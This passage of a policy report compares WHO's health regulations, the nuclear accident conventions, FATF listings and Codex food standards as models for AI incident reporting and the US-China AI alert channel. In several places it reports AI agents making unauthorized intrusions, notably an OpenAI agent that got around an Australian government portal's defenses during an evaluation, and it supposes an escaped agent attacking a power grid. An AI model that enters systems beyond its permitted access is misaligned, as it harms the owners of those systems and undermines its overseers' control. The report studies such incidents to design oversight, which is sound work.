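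WHO acted much faster in 2026. On 5 May, it received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). Twenty early samples tested negative on a standard Ebola test. On 15 May, a national laboratory identified the cause as Bundibugyo virus, a rarer species of Ebola virus. WHO blamed a "four-week detection gap", although by its own dates confirmation came about three weeks after the first known case.

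Tedros declared the emergency two days after the laboratory result. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he said it was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening the committee. Article 12 lists the committee's advice among the things a Director-General must consider, so one could question the decision to declare first. But the same article appears to allow it when the affected states agree, and both governments had been consulted. The committee met on 19 May and supported the decision. WHO published the formal temporary recommendations on 22 May in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

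The fast declaration did not contain the epidemic. By 2 December, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Insecurity and a lack of resources have kept health workers from tracing enough of the people exposed, and no approved vaccine existed when the outbreak began.

None of the three declarations required other governments to do anything. Individual governments made the binding decisions, some of which went against WHO's advice.

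### How many states followed the travel advice

The best measurement of compliance comes from the West African Ebola epidemic, during which WHO advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, checked how the 196 states bound by the regulations treated foreigners who had recently been in the worst-affected countries. In March and April 2015 they searched government, travel and news websites, and wrote to embassies when information was missing or contradictory. They obtained usable data on 187 states.

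Forty-three of these states, including Australia and Canada, refused such travelers entry. Another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, such as quarantine or a medical certificate. In total, 31 percent had exceeded or disregarded the advice. Some of the measures made little medical sense. Afghanistan required a certificate that a traveler was free of Ebola, but the disease can take 21 days to appear and a test may miss it until the third day of symptoms.

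The figure covers only restrictions in place seven months after the declaration, so it misses any that states had already lifted. About a quarter of the data came from travel or news websites. The figure is also not a count of legal breaches, because Article 43 permits some stricter measures. Even so, many governments clearly felt free to disregard WHO. The study found no clear negative consequences for those that did.

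More than two-thirds of the states stayed within the advice, with no threat of a penalty. Canada's record shows that advice can have considerable influence, but not reliably. Canada barred travelers during the West African epidemic but at first followed WHO's advice on COVID-19, when its chief public health officer said that the country would be "called to account" if it did anything different. In May 2026 it restricted travel again.

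Many other states did not follow WHO's advice on COVID-19. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* describes governments imposing selective travel bans, sometimes for domestic political reasons and without adequate evidence.

When WHO declared the 2026 emergency, it advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). It argued that such measures push people toward unmonitored crossings. Within two weeks, Canada and the United States had imposed travel restrictions and suspended visas for residents of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Uganda and South Sudan (Tasamba, *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026). Rwanda and Uganda had limited travel from the DRC.

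Tedros could only ask countries to reconsider their travel bans, which he said "discourage transparency", according to Ada Derana's *WHO urges countries to reconsider travel restrictions amid Ebola outbreak* (2026). In Uganda in June, he complained that the country was suffering economically despite reporting openly, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). This is a serious flaw in a reporting system, because a government that notifies WHO quickly may lose trade and tourism, and WHO cannot protect it. The next government therefore has a reason to delay.

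### How silence binds a state

WHO can update the regulations without waiting for each state to ratify the changes. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of member states, adopts amendments, and under WHO's constitution these bind every state that does not object in time. Treaty changes usually bind only the states that expressly accept them.

The Assembly adopted the latest amendments on 1 June 2024, and WHO notified governments on 19 September. Most had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the amendments or enter a reservation, which excludes or modifies part of them. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for governments that did neither. A state that could not change its domestic laws in time could declare this and take up to another year.

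Amendments adopted by the same method in 2022 cut the time for objections from 18 months to ten. Four states rejected those amendments, so they kept the 18-month period and had until 19 March 2026 to object to the 2024 amendments.

This method suits technical rules that need frequent revision. An AI agreement could use it to update a list of notifiable incidents as models gain new abilities, without sending each change through dozens of parliaments. The democratic drawback is that a government can bind its country by doing nothing, possibly without a vote or much public attention.

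The method also cannot bind a state that is determined to refuse. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments and says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of WHO. The regulations allow non-members to take part but cannot compel them to. In public health, the other states can still run most of the system without the United States, but an AI agreement without the United States would miss many of the developers it was meant to cover.

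### The Pandemic Agreement's limits on WHO

WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement, an ordinary treaty, on 20 May 2025. Under Article 22, the WHO Secretariat, including the Director-General, has no authority to direct a country's laws or policies, for example by imposing lockdowns or vaccination mandates.

WHO had no such power before, so the clause took nothing away from it. The clause's value was political, because it addressed the fear that the agreement would let WHO override national governments. Negotiators of an AI treaty could expect demands for a similar clause. A treaty that let an international body order a developer to withdraw a model would grant the kind of authority that Article 22 denies.

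Even with that assurance, the agreement has stalled. It cannot open for signature until members adopt an annex on sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and the vaccines and treatments developed from them. Members missed the original deadline of May 2026, and WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that they needed more time. Another round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. The new target is the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). By then the agreement will have gone two years without binding any state, whereas the 2024 amendments bound most states within 16 months of adoption.

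The unfinished annex contains one idea for dealing with companies directly, which is to use legally binding contracts. In a pandemic emergency, these would require participating manufacturers to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as donations. WHO could therefore have enforceable claims against a manufacturer without any power over its home government.

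An AI body could use similar contracts, in which a developer agrees in advance to suspend a model if independent experts make a specified finding. It would need to offer developers something in return. Manufacturers may want the pathogen data the new system would provide, but an AI body would have no equivalent unless governments created one, for example by making participation a condition of public contracts.

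### A virus has no owner, but a hosted model does

One of the better reasons for keeping WHO's recommendations non-binding is that health measures have to change the behavior of millions of people, and each country needs to decide how to adapt them to local conditions. This reason is much weaker for an order to suspend an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. In June, Anthropic took two models offline in under five hours.

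An AI model is more like a virus once its weights are public or stolen, because an order to the developer does not remove the copies. An international body would then have to rely on many governments to limit the damage, much as WHO does.

For a hosted model, the greater difficulty is that compliance depends on very few governments. WHO's travel advice during the West African epidemic was useful even though 31 percent of states went beyond it. Advice to withdraw a model would fail if the state with legal power over the developer rejected it, even if every other state accepted it. That state would also bear much of the commercial cost. High average compliance with health advice is therefore weak evidence that advice would work for AI.

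WHO's duty to report would transfer more easily to AI. In the Medicare case, a rule requiring notice within 24 hours of assessment might have led OpenAI to warn Australia about four weeks earlier, though OpenAI could have said it was still assessing the incident. Annex 2 leaves less room for that argument because it lists diseases that states must always report, even if there is only one case. An equivalent list for AI could include unauthorized entry into an outside system.

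WHO's verification procedure would have been less useful after the Hugging Face intrusion. When there is an outbreak, WHO knows to ask the government of the country where it is happening. Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, so an AI body would have had to question every government that hosts a developer, and those governments would have needed legal power to get answers from the companies.

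Uganda's experience also suggests that developers would be slower to notify an AI body if their notices regularly led to bans in other countries. WHO's rules give reporting states some protection by restricting the general release of their notifications to other states until there is an emergency, confirmed international spread or another specified reason. An AI agreement could do the same, but it would need an exception so that the victim could be told. Without one, even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare access to an international body in August, Australia might still not have heard about it in September.

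## Warning other states: the nuclear accident conventions and the US-China AI channel

On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn other countries, and no treaty required it to. Two days later, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish pressure, and did not disclose its full extent until 25 August, according to the newsletter The Option Space. On 26 September, governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents.

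Forty years later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The nuclear treaties are a useful comparison because they also give no international body the power to stop anything. They only require states to warn each other of an accident, and they help states cooperate afterwards.

### What the nuclear treaties require

The first treaty deals with warnings. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces its text. The duty falls on states, but it covers accidents at private companies under their jurisdiction or control. Article 1 sets a trigger with three parts:

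- The accident involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste site or the transport of nuclear fuel.
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
- The release has crossed a border, or may do so, and could matter for radiological safety in another state.

Nuclear weapons are not on the list. States may report accidents that fall outside the trigger, but they do not have to.

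When an accident meets all three conditions, the state must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the UN. This first notice gives the nature, time and place of the accident. The state must then promptly supply the data other governments need to protect people, including the likely cause, the make-up of the release and the weather forecast, and send updates as the emergency develops. Each party names a contact point that is available at all times, and the IAEA keeps the list.

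The convention requires states to give notice "forthwith" once an accident happens, but sets no deadline in hours. Health officials have 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization, but that period starts only after they have assessed the event, which leaves more room for a slow assessment.

The second treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, covers help after an accident. A state can ask other parties for experts, equipment or medical treatment, directly or through the IAEA. The parties it asks must quickly decide and tell it whether they can help, but they may refuse. The requesting state normally directs the work on its territory. The convention also settles practical matters that could otherwise delay a rescue team, such as who pays and whether foreign staff have legal immunity.

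Under these treaties, the IAEA passes on warnings and coordinates help. It cannot enter a damaged plant uninvited or order an operator to shut down a reactor. Its inspectors check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, not whether reactors are safe. For safety, it publishes standards that are advisory for states and sends review teams to plants when the host government asks. A later treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, requires a party to plan the closure of an unsafe plant that it cannot upgrade. The party itself makes that decision, and other governments can only question it at review meetings.

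A state that hides an accident covered by the Early Notification Convention breaks international law, but the convention sets no penalty. If a year of consultation fails to settle the dispute, another party can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless either state opted out of those procedures when joining.

### Why five months was enough

The Option Space attributes the speed mainly to the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, so neither Cold War bloc had to attend a conference called by the other. The agency also employed both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The newsletter argues that governments would probably have needed years without the agency.

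The drafters also had advisory guidelines to work from, which the IAEA had published on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents with cross-border effects in 1985. In July and August 1986, government experts turned them into two draft treaties in less than four weeks.

The rules for joining also helped. A state could bind itself by signature alone, without a vote in parliament, if its own law allowed. The Early Notification Convention needed only three states' consent to take effect. Three consented on the day it opened for signature, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986, as the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records. At first it bound very few states, because every other state had to consent for itself. The Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, has not opened for signature more than a year after its adoption.

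Above all, the treaties required little. A government that joined had to report a narrow class of accidents, but it still made every decision about its own reactors. No company faced a new international regulator. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required much more. It limited what companies could make and restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Governments agreed to it thirteen years after the first scientific warning, and by then the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes.

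The Option Space also cites two nuclear accidents that produced no new treaty at the time. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation and did no harm abroad, so other governments mostly treated it as an American problem. Fukushima in 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The newsletter concludes from such cases that a disaster leads to an agreement when it does clear harm across borders and when an institution and a workable solution already exist.

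That is plausible, but a handful of well-known cases cannot establish it. Fukushima is particularly weak evidence because the treaties on warning and assistance already existed by 2011, which left less to add. Chernobyl suggests that governments could reach an AI agreement quickly after a disaster if they had already worked out the details. It gives much less reason to expect a fast agreement on a power to stop models, because nobody in 1986 proposed putting a comparable power over reactors into these treaties.

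### A radioactive cloud that no state reported

The convention was tested in late September and early October 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel, and no government reported an accident. By November, France's nuclear safety institute had traced the likely source to an area between the Volga and the Urals. A research team led by the institute's Olivier Masson gathered more than 1,300 measurements and concluded in 2019 that the release probably came from Mayak, a Russian complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that there had been an accident. The IAEA collected measurements from its members, but it had no power to search Mayak for the cause.

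If the scientists are right, the accident happened at a type of facility that the convention lists, and the release crossed several borders. It is less clear whether Russia broke the convention, and no court has ruled on the question. The concentrations that reached other European countries were too low to threaten health, so Russia could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for them. But Article 1 also covers accidents that *may* have serious effects abroad, and the operator of a leaking plant cannot know on the first day where the wind will carry the release.

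Instruments in other countries detected both Chernobyl and the ruthenium release, so neighboring countries knew something had happened and staying silent was harder. Governments have no equivalent network for detecting incidents involving AI agents, and Australia learned of the Medicare access only because OpenAI reported it. A duty to warn is therefore more necessary for AI than for nuclear power, but breaches of it would be harder to detect.

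### What the United States and China agreed

China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). After the intrusions by OpenAI's agents became public, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, which took place alongside trade talks, as candid and constructive.

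Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended five days later, and each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which are nearly identical. Each has one sentence on the channel and also announces a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026".

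The two texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House used the term "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", and the State Council used "AI incidents". Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints the American list of results, includes a claim that the two leaders agreed to use the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference may not matter in practice, because the Trump administration uses the two terms for the same thing. But "superintelligence" ordinarily means AI far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid sending an alert could read the American text as excluding most incidents.

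Both texts leave out nearly everything that the nuclear convention specifies. They do not define an incident, name an office to send or receive alerts, or set a deadline. They also place no duty on companies. On 10 November Bessent narrowed the subject slightly by saying the channel was for "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

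Nor is there a treaty behind the two statements, so a government that kept quiet about a dangerous incident would break no legal duty.

### The November meeting

Bessent had expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, including an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which was the most specific result.

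The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing this agreement in two ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would leave many smaller decisions to machines. The Chinese account is more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

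Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing any. Trump also told a Fox News journalist that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). By early December neither government had published a trigger, a contact point or a deadline for the incident channel. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

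### Filling in the nuclear form for an AI incident

Article 5 of the Early Notification Convention lists eight kinds of information that a state must supply. The Medicare access is a good test case for them because the developer and the victim were in different countries. Suppose a similar convention for AI had bound the United States in mid-August, when OpenAI's security team had already recorded the access.

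| Nuclear convention | Equivalent for AI | Entry for the Medicare access |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When and where the system acted without permission, and what it did | Early on 19 June, Australian time; an agent entered a government statistics portal |
| Facility or activity involved | Developer, model and task | OpenAI; an internal evaluation in which the agent researched spending on medicines |
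| Cause and likely development | Weakness used, and whether others could use it | The agent got around the portal's defenses; the agency running the portal did not yet know how |
| Characteristics of the release | Data, passwords or copies of a model that left their owner's control | Aggregate statistics and internal file names; no evidence of access to patient records |
| Weather and water conditions | Network connections through which the problem could spread | Unknown |
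| Results of environmental monitoring | Activity logs of the developer and the victim | OpenAI's records of the run; Australia had no reason to check its own |
| Protective measures outside the site | Repairs, password changes and warnings to users | None, because Australia did not know |
| Predicted behavior of the release | Whether the system could do it again | Uncertain |

Most of the nuclear form works for AI incidents. The first four entries would have been enough for Australia to start repairs. The entries that depend on prediction work much less well, because nobody can forecast an AI agent's next step the way physicists can forecast where a radioactive cloud will go. An AI form would also need a new entry for how many copies of the model are running and who controls them, because thousands of customers may be using the same model, whereas a damaged reactor is in one place.

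The trigger for warning other states is a bigger problem than the form. If an AI convention copied the nuclear convention's test and covered only events that could matter for another state's safety, the US government could have decided that such a minor intrusion needed no warning, much as Russia could have decided about the ruthenium.

Experts interviewed by VOA disagreed about which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Medicare one, if it happened in China or the United States, would meet Triolo's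 test but probably not Chan's.

However, a low threshold is risky because a notice about an intrusion describes a weakness that may still be open, and a rival's intelligence service could use it. The nuclear convention lets a state supply information in confidence, but confidentiality only limits what the recipient passes on. For AI, a state could first report only that an intrusion had occurred and reserve the technical details for the owner of the affected system. Triolo also thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

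### Why domestic reporting has to come first

A government can warn other states only about incidents it knows of. Nuclear operators need licenses, and national regulators require them to report accidents, so a state that joined the 1986 convention usually had a domestic reporting system to rely on. Triolo argued that the United States and China would each need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

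The United States has only part of such a system. California and New York require developers to report incidents to state authorities, within 72 hours under the New York law. No federal law requires developers to report them to the federal government, which would be the one to warn China.

China has a broader plan for AI emergencies, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces how it developed. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. Two months later, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

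In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. They sort incidents into ten types, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. They also follow the four phases that Chinese law uses for other emergencies:

1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
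3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

This gives Chinese officials a vocabulary for deciding which events are serious enough to pass on. The US federal government lacks one. But the Chinese guidelines are advisory. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services for the public, so an accident during a company's internal tests could fall outside them, as it could fall outside the EU's rules. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they want regulators to require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safeguards for dangerous capabilities. More than 20 Chinese companies have signed safety commitments, but these are voluntary.

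The two countries' rules do overlap for the most severe incidents. Zhang and colleagues note that the top tier in China's plan for natural disasters, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, resembles California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Negotiators could probably agree on a threshold at that level, since both sets of rules already include a similar one. But it would be of little use for early warning, because none of the agent intrusions of 2026 came near it, and the other government would already know about a disaster of that size.

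### The case for a channel without rules

Supporters of the channel think detailed rules are out of reach for now. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to think it can catch up, so neither wants to reveal much. McGuire still saw value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

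After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in June 1963. Two months later they agreed to limit nuclear tests, and larger arms control treaties followed within a decade. The Option Space suggests that the early steps made the later ones possible, although the order of events alone cannot prove it. The hotline had no rules on when a leader must use it, but the agreement that created it specified the cable route and the equipment at each end, so both governments knew how a message would arrive. No comparable details of the US-China AI channel have been made public.

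Critics doubt that the channel will achieve much. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), carried by CNA, judged that Xi's visit was "marked more by pomp than substance". It also reported that before the summit Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes the more useful criticism that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and authorize the next step. It adds that this is harder because American officials change with each administration.

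A warning might also go unanswered. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defense chiefs, and China declined. An AI alert would likewise be hardest to deliver when each side suspects the other of an attack.

Incentives to send an alert are also weak. In his November interview, Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and called them dangerous. A Chinese official who reported an accident involving one of those models might reasonably expect Washington to use the report to argue for tighter chip controls. The US Commerce Department had tightened those controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. American developers would worry that a report would reveal their methods to Chinese competitors.

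These objections justify expecting little from the channel in its present form, but they do not show that it is worthless. It costs almost nothing, and neither government would have to accept regulation of its companies to set up a permanent contact point. Such a contact could help if an escaped agent attacked a Chinese power grid and Washington needed to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. A published rule for when to send an alert would help more than further general promises, because an official who can point to a rule takes less political risk by sending the alert.

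Even a US-China channel that worked well would cover only those two countries. The nuclear convention requires a state to warn every other state that may be affected, and the IAEA passes the warning on to its other members. Australia would have no right to an alert sent between the United States and China, even if the alert concerned an attack on an Australian system.

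## How anti-money-laundering and food standards gained penalties

The International Health Regulations and the nuclear accident conventions bind the states that joined them but set no penalty for a breach. International standards on money laundering and food safety are advisory, yet a country that ignores them can lose money because foreign banks may become reluctant to deal with it or trading partners may put tariffs on its exports. Governments created these consequences without turning either set of standards into a treaty.

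### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from passing their profits through banks. It now has about 40 members, including the United States, China and the European Commission. Its 40 Recommendations set out laws that governments should adopt, such as ones requiring banks to identify the real owner of an account and report suspicious payments. The Recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, most as members of nine regional bodies modeled on FATF.

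For its first decade, FATF relied on persuasion. It published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, and the present system dates from about 2010.

The process starts with a peer review. About five experts in law, finance and policing, many of them officials from other countries, study a country's laws and then visit for about ten working days. They grade how closely the laws match each recommendation. They also grade results in practice under 11 separate headings, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers.

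Under FATF's procedures, a country can fail its review by complying only partially, or not at all, with 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations. FATF gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in cash and bank deposits, because weak controls there could do the most damage. A country in these groups that fails usually has 12 months to improve. If it does not, FATF draws up an action plan with the government, asks for a high-level political commitment to it, and adds the country to a public list, commonly called the grey list.

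FATF can blacklist a country whose government refuses the commitment or makes too little progress. It then asks every country to make its banks apply extra checks to business with the listed country and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as restricting transactions. FATF's *grey list* (2026) had 22 names in June, and FATF removed four in October. The blacklist has three, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

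The wait between a bad review and a grey-listing is long.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From the evaluators' visit to the discussion of their report | At least 27 weeks |
| Observation period | Usually 12 months; usually two years for the least developed countries |
| Assessment of progress and decision on listing | About four months, until FATF's next meeting |

A country reviewed by FATF itself would therefore be added to the grey list about 16 months after its report is discussed and almost two years after the visit. Countries reviewed by a regional body often wait for one more meeting. FATF discussed its concerns about Kuwait in June 2024 (Financial Institutions News, 2024) and added Kuwait to the list in February 2026, about 20 months later (FATF, 2026).

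A member can nominate a country that it considers a serious risk, and FATF then skips the observation period. FATF did this with Pakistan in June 2018 at the request of the United States, but by early 2023 it had not listed any other country this way. Even a nomination takes months, because FATF updates its lists only three times a year.

### How much a grey-listing costs

FATF's rules do not forbid banks to do business with a grey-listed country. In the United States, a grey-listing does not by itself require a bank to apply extra checks to every customer with a link to that country, according to National Law Review. But the EU copies most of the grey list into its own list, which requires European banks to make extra checks.

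Much of the pressure comes from banks' own caution. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) explains that many banks keep a risk rating for each country in their compliance software and update it when FATF publishes a new list. A worse rating can trigger closer monitoring, lower limits or the closure of accounts held for banks in the listed country, which need them to send and receive foreign currency.

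The best-known estimate of the cost of grey-listing comes from an International Monetary Fund paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). It uses quarterly figures from 2000 to 2017 on foreign investment and lending, mostly to emerging and developing countries. Countries with weak controls on money laundering often have other problems that discourage investors, so simply comparing listed and unlisted countries would be misleading. Kida and Paetzold therefore assembled 2,842 variables that might matter, including interest rates, credit ratings and many combinations of them. They used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction, to find which variables predict capital inflows and, separately, which predict grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding both sets of variables constant.

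Inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP around the time of a listing (95 percent confidence interval, 4.6 to 10.5 percent). Only about a quarter of the quarterly declines in these countries during the global financial crisis were larger.

The estimate has serious limits. It rests on 28 listed countries, and the periods around their listings make up only 0.7 percent of the data. It also depends on the length of the period measured. Kida and Paetzold's main figure of 7.6 percent covers three quarters on each side of the announcement, and with one quarter on each side the fall is 4.8 percent. They left out the four quarters after the measured period to keep the recovery from distorting the result, and a separate analysis shows inflows rebounding soon after the fall. The 7.6 percent is therefore a temporary drop and cannot show how much a country loses over several years.

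Two later studies found smaller falls in inflows. One, by Lagarda and Verastegui of the Inter-American Development Bank, used data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and found a fall of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. It also compared flows just before and after FATF published each decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows returned when a country left the list. The data cover formal channels, so money that moved into cryptocurrency or informal transfers would appear as lost inflows.

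Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, doubt that listing has a general effect. They reran a 2019 study by the political scientist Julia Morse, which had found that listing reduced cross-border bank lending by about 15 percent. Gaps in the data had cut Morse's sample to ten listed countries. When Case-Ruchala and Nance included all 47, in the version of their study published in 2024, the decline shrank to between 2 and 3 percent and they could no longer distinguish it from chance. They found no significant fall in portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid either. They argue that banks consult dozens of lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, so they learn little from a country's place on one list.

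The 2026 estimate is probably the best of the three, because it covers more listed countries than the IMF paper and uses the exact timing of FATF's decisions. In that estimate, the losses were concentrated in emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. An average over all listed countries could easily hide a moderate effect on those countries, which may explain part of the disagreement.

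Governments fear the list more than these figures seem to justify. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of a listing was like "a gun to the head". Case-Ruchala and Nance think this fear makes many governments change their laws, whether or not investors leave. Changing the laws does not guarantee that they work. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that reviewers had rated effectiveness as low for 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

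### Countries without a vote, and countries that can block one

Most countries that follow FATF's standards are not FATF members. They did not write the rules and cannot vote on which countries go on its list, but they bear most of the consequences. Critics regard this as rule by a club of rich countries.

FATF's defenders reply that these countries joined the regional bodies voluntarily, take part in reviews there, and are represented at FATF's meetings through them. FATF has also given some of them more of a voice. Nigeria and Jamaica joined Kenya as guests at its meetings in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). A year later, its members agreed to tailor assessments to countries with little administrative capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

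The concessions are real but do not settle the matter, because guests can speak but cannot block a decision. Membership of a regional body is also not entirely voluntary, since under FATF's procedures any country that stays outside the system is subject to special review for that reason alone.

Members have much more protection. FATF decides by consensus, and in practice three or four objecting members can stop a proposal. Of the 65 jurisdictions it put on either list between 2010 and 2020, none belonged to the G7 and only Argentina and Turkey belonged to the G20. During a review of FATF's procedures that began in 2019, Britain and several regional bodies supported a plan to put a member under special scrutiny for a single very poor result. Under that plan, the United States would have faced scrutiny in 2016 because it did not collect information on the real owners of companies. Canada and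 China would also have qualified for scrutiny, and some of the members at risk blocked the plan.

The United States passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but it has not put Russia on its grey or black list, despite Ukrainian requests.

### How food standards became a legal benchmark

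The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies founded in 1963, writes food standards, such as the maximum amount of a pesticide or veterinary drug that may remain in meat. Governments could ignore these standards without legal consequences until 1 January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was established and its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures took effect. The agreement covers food safety and animal and plant health.

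The agreement names Codex as the source of international food safety standards. Under Article 3, members must base their food safety rules on international standards where these exist. If a country's rule conforms to the standard, the WTO presumes it is lawful. A country can set a stricter rule if it has a scientific justification, normally a risk assessment. Other members can challenge a stricter rule before a WTO panel. If the country loses and does not change the rule, the WTO can authorize the members that challenged it to raise tariffs against the country.

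So governments accepted one general clause, which gives legal weight to standards that Codex adopts later, without any parliament ratifying them. The EU's AI Act similarly gives legal weight to the voluntary Code of Practice for AI models.

However, the clause exposes a country to penalties only for restricting food more than Codex recommends. A country does not break any WTO rule by setting no limit on drug residues, although other countries may refuse its meat.

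### The beef hormones dispute

In 1989 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, which American and Canadian farmers used widely. In 1991 Codex members rejected proposed standards that would have declared such meat safe. In July 1995, six months after the WTO agreement took effect, they approved standards for five of the six disputed hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. Those standards then became the benchmark for judging the European ban.

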